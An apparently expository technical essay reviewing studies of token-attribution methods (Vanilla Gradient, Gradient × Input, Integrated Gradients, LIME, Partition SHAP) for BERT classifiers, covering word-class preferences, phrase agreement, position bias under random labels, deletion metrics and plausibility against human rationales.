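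### Determiners and nouns

Vanilla Gradient selected the largest share of nouns and Gradient × Input the smallest. To see what Gradient × Input selected instead, Kamp and colleagues looked inside noun phrases. They kept only phrases of at least two tokens in which Vanilla Gradient, Gradient × Input, LIME and Partition SHAP had each selected at least one token. Of the two-token phrases, 73% (1,963) consisted of a determiner and a noun, like "the ships".

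In two-token phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, Vanilla Gradient selected the noun in 1,951 cases, or 99%. Gradient × Input selected the determiner in 899 of those 1,951 phrases, a little under half. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the two methods systematically choose different words within the same phrase, and that choosing both words is uncommon. As evidence, they report that Vanilla Gradient selected 57% of all tokens in these phrases and Gradient × Input selected 60%, where selecting one token per phrase would give 50%.

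These percentages also show how often Gradient × Input selected the determiner and left out the noun. If it selected 60% of the tokens, it selected 1.2 per phrase, so it must have selected both words in about 20% of the phrases. Subtracting those from the 46% in which it selected the determiner leaves 26%. The same arithmetic for both methods gives these approximate shares:

| Selected in the phrase | Vanilla Gradient | Gradient × Input |
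|---|---|---|
| Noun only | 85% | 54% |
| Determiner only | 1% | 26% |
| Both | 14% | 20% |

Gradient × Input thus selected the noun in about three quarters of the phrases, more often than it selected the determiner. In about a quarter, Vanilla Gradient selected the noun and Gradient × Input selected only the determiner. The methods do differ, because Vanilla Gradient almost never left out the noun, but both seem to prefer nouns, Vanilla Gradient strongly and Gradient × Input weakly.

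The shares could also be different for noun phrases in general, because the comparison includes only phrases in which all four methods selected something. There is only one such phrase for every five sentence pairs. LIME and Partition SHAP tend to avoid stop words, so this requirement probably favours phrases with an important noun.

### Phrases as units

If two methods select different words from the same phrase, a comparison of tokens counts this as complete disagreement. Kamp and colleagues therefore also compared the methods by syntactic span, a short phrase that a parser finds and they treat as one unit. The phrases don't overlap, and each punctuation mark counts as its own phrase. On average, a text has 24.4 tokens and 15.3 phrases. A method targets a phrase if it selects at least one token in it.

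The sentence "The workers are unloading the ships." consists of the phrases "The workers", "are unloading", "the ships" and the full stop. If one method selects "workers", "unloading" and "ships" and another selects "The", "are" and "the", they have no token in common, so their agreement on tokens is 0.5, the minimum for two methods. But they select from the same three phrases, so their agreement on phrases is 1.

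Kamp and colleagues did not add up the scores of the tokens in a phrase. They considered doing so questionable because one method may systematically favour the main word and another the words that modify it.

With dynamic k, the average agreement between pairs of methods was 0.61 on tokens and 0.69 on phrases. Part of this increase is due to chance, since it is easier to agree on one of 15 phrases than on one of 24 tokens. Kamp and colleagues estimated chance agreement by shuffling lists of 100 items a thousand times. They marked 16 items as selected for tokens, because four tokens are 16% of the average text, and 23 for phrases, because four tokens usually fall into three or four phrases. Chance agreement was 0.54 on tokens and 0.57 on phrases, so the methods' agreement exceeded chance by 0.07 on tokens and 0.12 on phrases.

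However, the baselines assume four selected tokens, while the agreement scores come from the original dynamic k, which selected 5.7 on average. Selecting more tokens increases chance agreement. The shuffled profiles in the same paper are a fairer baseline because they also use dynamic k. Averaged over the six methods, a method's agreement with its own shuffled profiles was 0.58 on tokens and 0.66 on phrases. The agreement scores therefore exceed chance by only about 0.03 in both cases, and most of the rise from 0.61 on tokens to 0.69 on phrases comes from having fewer units to choose from.

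The same problem affects another result. Switching from four tokens to dynamic k raised phrase agreement by up to 0.07 for pairs that included Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradient, and these two methods' agreement with each other rose most. But the switch also raised the number of phrases each of these two methods targeted from fewer than four to almost seven. Two random selections of phrases would gain about 0.07 in agreement from that increase alone. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that targeting more phrases makes agreement easier, which was one reason for revising dynamic k.

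The next table uses the revised version, which counts only peaks above the mean of the positive scores. Each margin is a method's highest agreement with another method minus its agreement with its own shuffled profiles.

| Method | Phrases, shuffled | Phrases, other methods | Margin on phrases | Margin on tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.60 | 0.61–0.83 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.60 | 0.61–0.83 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
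| Vanilla Gradient | 0.64 | 0.64–0.72 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradient × Input | 0.61 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.60 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Integrated Gradient | 0.59 | 0.61–0.64 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Only Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient have a larger margin on phrases than on tokens. As the determiners suggest, these two methods may sometimes select a neighbour of the word that other methods select. But their margin is only 0.02 larger on phrases, so selecting neighbouring words can explain only a small part of their disagreement with the other methods.

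### When a phrase is too large a unit

Whether two words from the same phrase are equally good answers depends on the task. In one e-SNLI example, the first sentence is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the second describes an adult walking away "empty-handed". The annotators marked "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" as the reasons for the contradiction. If one method selects "stick" and another selects the "a" before it, treating them as the same answer loses little.

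Kamp and colleagues defend using phrases for e-SNLI by arguing that the task is hard enough that examples with different labels don't differ by exactly one word. They warn that the choice between a main word and its modifier can matter a great deal in other tasks, but it can matter in e-SNLI too. If one sentence mentions "a red shirt" and the other "a blue shirt", the contradiction lies in the colours, and a method that selects "shirt" in both sentences misses it. Determiners can also be decisive, as in "No dogs are running" and "Some dogs are running", which contradict each other and differ only in their first word.

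If methods were compared by the phrases they select, a method that selects "film" in the phrase "a dull film" would count as agreeing fully with one that selects "dull". Only "dull" explains a negative verdict, since "film" also appears in "a great film". Comparing phrases is also a problem for a developer looking for a shortcut, who needs to find the exact token that the model relies on. Phrases are more suitable for showing a reader which part of a long text to look at.

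Phrases may also be too small to capture some near misses. Because punctuation marks count as separate phrases, a method that selects a full stop instead of the noun before it gets no credit. Kamp and colleagues note that counting punctuation separately may have affected the phrase agreement of methods that often select it.

### Sums that cancel

All six methods were applied to the same model and sentences, so the differences in which words were selected must come from the methods. It is less clear which part of a method causes them. Judging by the methods' names, the cause may be multiplying by the input or averaging gradients along a path, but the two groups also differ in how they turn the numbers for a token into one score.

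In the current version of ferret, Vanilla Gradient adds up absolute values, so its scores are never negative. The 2024 results from Kamp and colleagues suggest that the release they used did the same. At all six thresholds they tried for dynamic k, Vanilla Gradient's k was the same whether they used all scores or only positive ones, while every other method's k changed.

The other three gradient methods add up signed numbers, and only these three select many stop words and punctuation marks. LIME and Partition SHAP also produce signed scores, but they calculate one number per token directly, so nothing cancels within a token.

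Suppose that the 768 numbers for each token are equally likely to be positive or negative, and that those for "ships" are typically twice as large as those for "the". A sum of absolute values will practically always rank "ships" first. In a signed sum, positive and negative numbers cancel, so the scores for both words will scatter evenly around zero and "the" will get the higher score half the time. The signs aren't random in a real model, but if much of the sum cancels, the ranking will still move towards chance. This fits the shares of stop words and punctuation in the first table.

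The direct test would be to give Gradient × Input an unsigned score and count the word classes again. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) came close to this in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They calculated Gradient × Input for BERT on e-SNLI with both the mean of the signed numbers and the L2 norm, which ignores the signs. They did not count word classes, but they measured how highly each version ranked the words that annotators had marked. They also masked words in order of their scores and measured the area under the model's performance curve.

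| Scores | Match with annotators (higher is better) | Masking test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.297 | 56.1 |
| Gradient × Input, signed mean | 0.356 | 57.0 |
| Gradient × Input, L2 norm | 0.624 | 37.1 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.615 | 38.0 |

When its scores kept their signs, Gradient × Input was barely better than random scores on the first measure and no better on the second. Without signs, it was about as good as the plain gradient on both. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. For the plain gradient, the mean did as well as the norm (0.614), probably because the researchers had taken absolute values before averaging. When Bastings and colleagues averaged signed gradients in their shortcut tests, the mean did much worse than the norm.

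Cancelling is therefore a likely cause of much of the grouping. The case for calling Gradient × Input unreliable in general is also weaker, because an unsigned version might be grouped with Vanilla Gradient. However, an unsigned score can't show whether a word supports the label or opposes it.

### Other tasks and models

An earlier study, *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2020), applied an unsigned version of Integrated Gradients to a BERT model that finds the answer to a question in a passage. The researchers multiplied the averaged gradients by the input and took the L2 (Euclidean) norm. According to Kamp and colleagues, nouns were the most common type of word among the top five in every layer, and punctuation and stop words each made up about 10%.

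Kamp and colleagues see the share of punctuation as a replication of their own result. They found a share of about 40% for stop words, and suggest that the difference there may come from the task. But the scoring also differed, and one would expect fewer stop words if nothing cancels. The match on punctuation is weak evidence of a preference, because 10% is close to chance for e-SNLI and may be for longer passages too.

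Ramnath and colleagues also found that the selected words depend on which layer of the network the method explains. They separately scored the input to each of BERT's 12 layers. On the SQuAD dataset, passage words that also occurred in the question made up 23% of the five highest-scoring words in the first layer and 12% in the last. The share of words from the answer rose from 27% to 35%. These changes must come from the network, because the formula was the same in every layer. For "how many" and "how much" questions, the share of the passage's numbers that reached the top five rose from 5.6% to 15.5%.

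The kinds of words selected also depend on the type of model. *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) compared neural networks with older text classifiers. According to Kamp and colleagues' summary, an LSTM and two older models, XGBoost and a support vector machine, favoured different parts of speech on the same data and task. Lai and colleagues also found that post-hoc methods produced more similar sets of important words than the models' built-in measures did.

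Kamp and colleagues' 2024 study covers only one DistilBERT classifier. It can show that the six methods favour different words on that classifier, but not that each method would favour the same words on another. In their 2025 experiments with random labels, Vanilla Gradient favoured particular words far more strongly on ModernBERT than on BERT.

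## Measuring method bias with random labels and reordered sentences

When a method repeatedly selects certain words in natural text, the selection may be correct, because the model may rely on those words. Kamp and colleagues (2025) therefore trained classifiers on texts in which no word or position was related to the label. They reason that if a method still favours the first token or the full stop, the preference can't come from the task.

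Researchers had already used random labels to test attribution methods on images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of training images and trained networks until they matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which they could do only by memorising them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit for a network trained this way. The paper compares attributions for such networks with those for a network trained on the true labels. Kamp and colleagues instead compare attributions with a fixed standard, an even spread over all positions and words.

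### Texts with nothing to learn

Each input has 20 tokens and one of two labels, assigned at random. There are three datasets:

- random mixtures of "table", "the" and the full stop
- random mixtures of full stops and commas
- random orderings of a set of different punctuation marks, each used once

Each dataset has 8,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on each one with ten random seeds, for a total of 60 classifiers. As intended, the classifiers did no better than guessing, with F1 scores from 0.33 to 0.55. If the score is an average over the two classes, a classifier that gives every input the same label gets 0.33, so some runs may have done that.

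The researchers ran ferret's six default methods on every test input and recorded each method's highest-scoring token, excluding the start and end markers. Each method thus makes 1,000 selections per classifier. One distribution gives the share of these selections at each position, and another gives the share for each word or punctuation mark.

### Three distances

To compare two distributions P and Q, Kamp and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance. It measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two. In its standard form, with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2, it is

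D(P, Q) = √[½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)]

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a method selects a full stop in 75% of inputs and a comma in 25%, and the standard is an even split. The averages are 0.625 and 0.375. The first sum is 0.75 log₂(0.75/0.625) + 0.25 log₂(0.25/0.375) = 0.051, and the second is 0.047. The mean of the two sums is 0.049, and the distance is its square root, 0.22.

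The table illustrates various distances for 20 positions. It assumes that a method puts some share of its selections on one position and spreads the rest evenly over the other 19.

| Share of selections on one position | Distance from an even spread |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.53 |
| 76% | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.92 |

Kamp and colleagues calculate three such distances for each method, model and dataset:

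- **Distance between runs (Bias-cons):** the average distance between the distributions from two seeds, over all 45 pairs of seeds. A low value means that the preference is the same whatever the seed.
- **Distance from uniform (Bias-agg):** the distance between the pooled selections of all ten runs and an even spread.
- **Distance from other methods (Bias-attr):** the average distance between a method's pooled selections and those of each of the other five methods.

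The second distance includes any unevenness contributed by the model or the method. The third is meant to isolate the method's contribution, because all six methods explain the same classifiers.

### Preferences for positions and words

The next table gives the distance from uniform, averaged over the six methods.

| Tokens in the input | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Words, BERT | Words, ModernBERT |
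|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Kamp and colleagues had suggested beforehand that ModernBERT might have less position bias and less lexical bias than BERT. BERT learns a separate embedding for each position, whereas ModernBERT uses rotary embeddings, which represent how far apart two tokens are. ModernBERT did have the smaller position bias in 13 of 18 combinations of dataset and method, but BERT had the smaller lexical bias in 15 of 18.

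They describe the pattern as a trade-off between the two kinds of bias. With only two models, which also differ in size and pretraining data, it is just as likely that ModernBERT happens to be better on one and worse on the other. The 18 combinations also aren't independent tests, because six methods explain each set of classifiers.

The seed also affected the results. For position, the average distance between runs was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT. Two methods that selected positions at random would be about 0.08 apart with 1,000 selections each, so individual runs clearly favoured some positions. Kamp and colleagues confirmed this with a simulation of random selections and concluded that there is a reproducible pattern across seeds. That conclusion doesn't follow, because if one run favoured the first position and another the last, they would also be further apart than random selections.

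The pooled selections are better evidence of a shared preference, because preferences that differ from run to run partly cancel. Ten runs aren't enough to cancel them completely, so even if the runs had only mild and unrelated preferences, the pooled selections would be about a fifth as far from uniform as the runs are from one another, or about 0.05 here. Most of the position averages are well above 0.05, but the lexical averages are only 0.04 to 0.06, so they may not reflect any shared preference for particular words.

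### Vanilla Gradient and the first token

Vanilla Gradient was farthest from the other methods on position in five of the six settings. This table compares it with the two methods that hide words.

| Setting | Partition SHAP, from uniform | LIME, from uniform | Vanilla Gradient, from uniform | Partition SHAP, from others | LIME, from others | Vanilla Gradient, from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
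| "table", "the", full stops; BERT | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| "table", "the", full stops; ModernBERT | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Full stops, commas; BERT | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Full stops, commas; ModernBERT | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Different marks; BERT | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Different marks; ModernBERT | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

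The most extreme value, 0.66, comes from ModernBERT on full stops and commas, where Vanilla Gradient strongly favoured the first token. On the same inputs, plain Integrated Gradient was more even across positions but selected full stops more often than commas. With BERT, the methods mostly favoured tokens towards the end of the input.

On ModernBERT, Vanilla Gradient's distance from uniform dropped from 0.66 to 0.05 when the inputs contained different punctuation marks instead of full stops and commas. The formula and the type of model were the same, so the preference for the first token is not a fixed property of the method. This supports the idea in the paper's title that bias is a product of several factors. It fits less well with the paper's conclusion that the bias of outlying methods should come from the method, not the model.

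### Whether an even spread is the right standard

Kamp and colleagues treat an even spread as the absence of bias because random labels couldn't teach the model to rely on any particular position. But even if a classifier learned nothing about the labels, its output may still depend more on some positions than on others. A faithful method would then select those positions more often.

Language models have such tendencies even before fine-tuning. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, examined eight pretrained models, including BERT and ModernBERT. Dense retrievers represent queries and documents as lists of numbers and match them by similarity. Before fine-tuning, models of BERT's type mildly favoured the beginning of a text, and models that generate text from left to right favoured the end.

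Fine-tuning then changed these preferences. Yu and colleagues trained each model on questions whose answers came only from the beginning, middle or end of a document, or equally from all three. The models retrieved best when answers were in the positions their training data had emphasised. For BERT, the worst position scored 28% below the best after training on beginnings, 53% below after training on ends, and 14% below after balanced training. For ModernBERT, the gaps were 43%, 34% and 9%.

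Balanced training rewards a model for relying on content wherever it appears, but random labels don't reward any particular behavior, so a positional preference from pretraining could easily survive. ModernBERT's preference for the first token would fit this explanation, but BERT's preference for the end doesn't match the mild early preference that Yu and colleagues measured.

Even a network with random weights may treat positions differently, so this unevenness needn't come from any data. In the type of attention block that *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) analyses, the output at position i before training is roughly an average over i tokens. Averages of more unrelated numbers vary less, so the spread of the output shrinks in proportion to 1/√i, and at position 16 it is a quarter of its value at position 1. This derivation doesn't apply to BERT, where every token can draw on the whole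 input.

A model that has learned its task perfectly can also give uneven attribution profiles even when there is no word to highlight. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned RoBERTa 200 times on ten-word sentences. In one class, every sentence contained the name "John", and in the other, a random word took its place. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a profile of word scores for each run, then correlated it with the average profile of the other runs. For sentences with "John", the correlations were close to perfect, and the profiles singled out the name. For sentences without it, the correlations were still around 0.7, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between two individual runs. The highest scores in these sentences tended to fall at the beginning and end and around the replaced word.

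Those runs shared both an attribution method and a pretrained model, so either could have caused the pattern. This ambiguity has led other researchers to the opposite conclusion from Kamp and colleagues. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured how much each position contributes to predicting the next word in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They used layer conductance, a relative of Integrated Gradients that scores the network's internal states. They moved a ten-word window along each text one word at a time, so every word they counted appeared once at each position in the window.

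The position profiles were almost identical for eight different texts and one with its words scrambled, with correlations above 0.99. Rahimi and colleagues take this as confirmation that the pattern comes from the model, but scrambling the words rules out only the text as the source. An attribution method with a built-in bias toward late positions would also give stable profiles, and they used only one method. Kamp and colleagues compared six methods on the same classifiers. Their comparison shows that the methods contribute to the pattern, but not which method correctly describes the classifier's response to position.

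### Signs as a possible cause

Vanilla Gradient may stand out because it is the only one of the six methods in ferret without negative scores. Suppose a classifier is three times as sensitive to the first token as to any other, but the direction of the effect varies from input to input. A signed method might give the first token +3 in half the inputs and −3 in the other half, and give every other token a score between −1 and 1. The first token would then have the highest score only half the time. A method without signs would give the first token 3 in every input and always rank it highest.

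In this example, Vanilla Gradient would be the most "biased" method and also the one that best revealed how unevenly the classifier reacts. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened. Replacing the token at each position and measuring how much the classifier's output changes in either direction would test it. If the first token had the largest effect, Vanilla Gradient's preference would be at least partly accurate. Taking the absolute values of Gradient × Input's scores would show whether it then favours the same positions.

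A method that selected tokens at random would also spread its selections evenly, and would be closest to uniform in every setting apart from sampling noise. Plain Integrated Gradient had BERT's lowest position bias on full stops and commas, 0.11, but on natural sentences it agreed with other methods hardly better than with its own shuffled profiles. Its low bias may be another sign that its selections contain little information.

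### Deletion metrics on models that learned nothing

Kamp and colleagues also used these classifiers to test the comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics. They expected a method with a large distance from uniform to be relatively unfaithful, because the model should not have learned to associate any position or word with a label. A useful metric would then give Vanilla Gradient a worse score than the others.

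Neither metric did. On the inputs with different punctuation marks, average comprehensiveness was no further than 0.01 from zero for any method. Sufficiency was within 0.03 of zero for BERT and within 0.07 for ModernBERT, and Vanilla Gradient got 0.00 on both metrics for both models. A sufficiency of zero would normally indicate a perfect explanation, and a comprehensiveness of zero a useless one. (The paper's text swaps the definitions of the two metrics, but its formulas are the usual ones.)

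One likely reason is that a classifier that has learned nothing gives nearly the same probabilities for every input, so deleting a token has little effect. Another is that, according to the paper, both metrics use the probability of the correct label, which is random here. Suppose that deleting the first token always lowers the probability of label A by 0.2 and raises that of label B by 0.2. Comprehensiveness is then 0.2 for inputs labelled A and −0.2 for inputs labelled B, so it averages zero over a balanced test set even though the classifier responds to the token. The sufficiency score of about 0.07 for Partition SHAP on ModernBERT is too far from zero to fit this calculation, so the code may have used a different label.

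Kamp and colleagues suggest using near-zero scores to check that a model has not exploited accidental patterns in its data. This check has little value if the scores use random correct labels, because the average would be near zero for almost any model. Using the model's own predicted label avoids this problem. Zafar and colleagues used predicted labels in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, and their deletion test distinguished attribution methods from random scores even on classifiers with untrained top layers. Such a test could be informative about a model that had learned nothing, but it would measure whether the selected tokens affect the output, and a method that favors the first token might pass.

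### Outliers and the distance from uniform

If explanations that differ from the rest are more likely to be wrong, a user could discard outliers without measuring faithfulness. Kamp and colleagues tested this by checking whether the method furthest from the others was also the furthest from uniform. It was in all six settings for position and in four of six for words. If the two distances were unrelated, we would expect this in about one of the six settings.

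However, the two distances are related by construction. If five methods spread their selections evenly and a sixth is 0.5 from uniform, the sixth is also 0.5 from each of the others, while each of the five is on average only 0.1 from the rest. The sixth must therefore have the largest distance on both measures, and this agreement adds no information about its faithfulness.

Not all the real methods are close to uniform, but a weaker version of the argument still applies. The Jensen-Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their distances from a third. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, Vanilla Gradient was 0.66 from uniform and the other five methods averaged about 0.24. Its average distance from them therefore had to be at least 0.42, and the measured value was 0.51.

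In the same setting, LIME is a clear counterexample to the rule that outliers are biased. Its distance from uniform was only 0.07, the lowest of the six methods, but its distance from the other methods was 0.31, second only to Vanilla Gradient's. Discarding the two greatest outliers would have removed both the most and the least biased method by Kamp and colleagues' standard. When several methods share a preference, a method without it can look like an outlier.

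### Three sentences in all six orders

A random-label classifier has no valid basis for its predictions, so the methods had nothing correct to find. The second experiment uses a learnable task, deciding whether a text describes causes and effects. The sentences come from documents on climate change, Russian politics and traffic congestion, and the causal ones contain explicit markers such as "because" or "depend on".

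Kamp and colleagues grouped sentences in threes, either all causal or all non-causal, and included each group in all six possible orders. This gave 5,400 training texts and 600 test texts. BERT and ModernBERT both reached F1 scores above 0.98. This time, the researchers recorded only whether each method's highest-scoring token was in the first, second or third sentence.

Using all six orders makes an even spread across positions a better standard than before. If a method always selects the sentence with the strongest marker in a group, its selections are still spread evenly, because that sentence comes first twice, second twice and third twice. The same holds if a method selects longer sentences more often, so any unevenness has to come from the order itself.

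Position bias was generally small. For ModernBERT on non-causal texts, the distance from uniform was between 0.01 and 0.03 for all six methods. On causal texts, it was 0.01 for LIME and 0.11 for Partition SHAP, which would correspond to selecting one of the three sentences in about 46% of cases and each of the others in 27%. For BERT, the selections leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially on non-causal texts. The distances between runs were also small, from 0.03 to 0.15, partly because three sentence positions leave less room for differences than 20 token positions do.

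The selected words varied more than their positions in the text. With BERT, LIME mostly selected causal verbs such as "produce" and "triggered". With ModernBERT, plain Integrated Gradient selected some causal verbs but also punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "temperature". On non-causal texts, the methods selected more function words and punctuation, as one might expect when a label depends on the absence of a signal.

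Even here, a method that gives one sentence more weight may be correct. A causal text contains three signals, and any one of them is enough for the right answer. The training data doesn't make the last signal more useful than the others, but a model can still learn to weigh them unequally. If BERT happens to rely more on the last sentence, a faithful method should show it. The difference between Partition SHAP and LIME on ModernBERT is more informative, because both methods hide words in the same classifiers, but only one showed a noticeable effect of position.

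### Outliers that change with the task

On the causal texts, the method furthest from the others was again the furthest from uniform for both models. This was plain Integrated Gradient for BERT and Partition SHAP for ModernBERT, instead of Vanilla Gradient as before. On BERT's non-causal texts, Partition SHAP and Integrated Gradient × Input stood out.

On e-SNLI, by contrast, Kamp and colleagues (2023) found that Vanilla Gradient agreed with the majority of methods, as did LIME and Partition SHAP. These results are compatible if Vanilla Gradient finds strong signals well but defaults to a particular position in the text when there are none. The shortcut experiments by Bastings and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since an unsigned gradient found nearly every planted token in BERT. But the classifiers, tasks and measures all differ, so the explanation is a guess.

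A user who chooses a method by consensus can't apply the result from one model and task to another, because the outliers change. Dropping Vanilla Gradient because of the random-label results would exclude one of the methods closest to the majority on e-SNLI, while keeping it because of e-SNLI might lead a user to trust a highlighted first token that means very little. The comparison has to use the classifier and kind of text the user wants to explain. If sentence order doesn't affect the right answer, reordering the sentences is an easy test to add, because it reveals methods that follow a sentence's position instead of the sentence itself and requires no retraining.

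## Comparison with words that people highlight

Researchers also compare attribution methods by plausibility, which is how closely each method's scores match human rationales, the words that people highlight. Two often-cited studies disagree about which methods match better.

### Overlap and ranking scores

Let H be the set of tokens that a person marked, and M the set that a method selected. The two common overlap scores are

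IOU = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

F1 = 2|H ∩ M| / (|H| + |M|)

Intersection over union (IOU) is the same as the Jaccard overlap. Since F1 equals 2·IOU/(1 + IOU), methods always rank in the same order under both scores on a single text. Both scores need a value of k, which researchers usually set to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset.

Average precision uses the order of the whole profile and needs no k. For each marked token, the evaluator takes all the tokens ranked at least as high and calculates what share of them the person marked. The score is the average of these shares, and it is 1 if every marked token ranks above every unmarked token.

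In the earlier example, "Great movie for a great nap!", an annotator who understood the joke might mark "great nap" as the reason for calling the review negative.

| Method | Top two tokens | IOU | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | nap, movie | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Partition SHAP | Great, great | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.39 to 0.64 |

Partition SHAP's average precision depends on how the evaluator breaks the tie between the two occurrences of "great", but it is lower than Vanilla Gradient's either way because Partition SHAP ranks "nap" last. However, the classifier had classified this review as positive, and Partition SHAP did better than Vanilla Gradient on the deletion tests that Attanasio and colleagues ran for this sentence. Its comprehensiveness was 0.41, against 0.34 (higher is better), and its sufficiency was 0.09, against 0.21 (lower is better).

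### How much people mark

A plausibility score is hard to interpret without the score for random rankings, which rises with the share of words that people marked. In the data that Atanasova and colleagues used, annotators marked about 7% of the words in long film reviews, 19% in the sentence pairs of e-SNLI and 49% in tweets labelled with a sentiment. Random rankings had an average precision of 0.08 on the reviews, 0.30 on the sentence pairs and 0.57 on the tweets. A method that scores 0.6 is therefore twice as good as chance on the sentence pairs but hardly better than chance on the tweets.

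People also differ in how much they mark. Annotators in e-SNLI marked four tokens on average, with a standard deviation of three, which reflects differences between texts as well as between annotators. If a method always selects four tokens and the annotator marked only one, the IOU can't exceed 0.25. In 2023, Kamp and colleagues used texts with three annotators and scored each token by the share who had marked it. Only four scores were possible (0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1), so there were many ties, which they broke at random. Scoring one annotator's highlights against another's would give a useful reference point, because it is unreasonable to expect a method to match people better than they match each other.

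### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Atanasova and colleagues compared attribution methods on three tasks and three kinds of network, training each network five times. The table shows average precision for BERT. Occlusion scores each token by the effect of replacing only that token, and Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the tokens.

| Scores from | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
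|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Occlusion | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Gradient, unsigned | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × Input, signed | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Gradient × Input, unsigned | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.77 |

The unsigned gradient methods generally match people's highlights best, clearly on sentence pairs and narrowly elsewhere. However, LIME beats the plain gradient on tweets, and it matches best on film reviews with a convolutional network.

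Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (2022). They fine-tuned BERT to detect misogyny in English and Italian tweets, judged gradient methods unreliable, and recommended two methods that hide words, Partition SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion. In one of their examples, the classifier wrongly labelled "You are a smart woman" misogynous. The first row of the table gives the change in the probability of that label, in percentage points, when a word is removed.

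| | You | are | a | smart | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removal | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | −47.6 |
| Gradient | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.17 | 0.18 | −0.09 | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.78 |
| Sampling-and-Occlusion | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

The researchers judged a handful of profiles against their own expectations, as they state in a footnote. They had no human rationales, calculated no plausibility scores, and left a systematic evaluation with annotators to future work.

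Attanasio and colleagues also meant something different by a plausible explanation than Atanasova and colleagues, who asked whether a profile matches the reasons for the correct label. "You are a smart woman" contains no reason to call it misogynous, so an annotator would have nothing to mark. Attanasio and colleagues found the high scores for "woman" plausible because other researchers had already shown that such classifiers react to words for women. Their judgment relied on an expectation about the model's faults, so it is closer to a test of faithfulness.

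### Task, model, k and implementation

Kamp and colleagues, who pointed out the conflict, suggest that the task, the data, the model and the choice of k may affect such results. The model is an unlikely cause here because both studies used BERT. The choice of k can't be the cause, because average precision doesn't need a k and Attanasio and colleagues looked at whole profiles. The task may matter, although both studies included tweets.

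Differences in implementation probably explain more. The plain gradient is the only method that the two studies share. Much of the misogyny study's evidence against gradient methods comes from Integrated Gradients, which Atanasova and colleagues did not test. The misogyny study used signed scores for Integrated Gradients, and signed Gradient × Input also did badly in Atanasova and colleagues' study.

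The studies also looked at different properties of a profile. In the example above, the gradient and Partition SHAP both rank "woman" first, so if "woman" were the rationale, both would have an average precision of 1. Integrated Gradients ranks it fourth and would score 0.25. The gradient looks worse in the table because it gives "smart" almost the same score as "woman". A reader looking at shaded words would notice how close the two scores are, but average precision only takes their order into account.

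Some of the same researchers later measured plausibility with human rationales. In the paper on *ferret*, Attanasio and colleagues averaged the scores for ten posts labelled as hate speech and found that Gradient was the most plausible method, followed by SHAP. Ten posts are too few to establish the order, but the result suggests that how plausibility is judged matters at least as much as what the texts are about.

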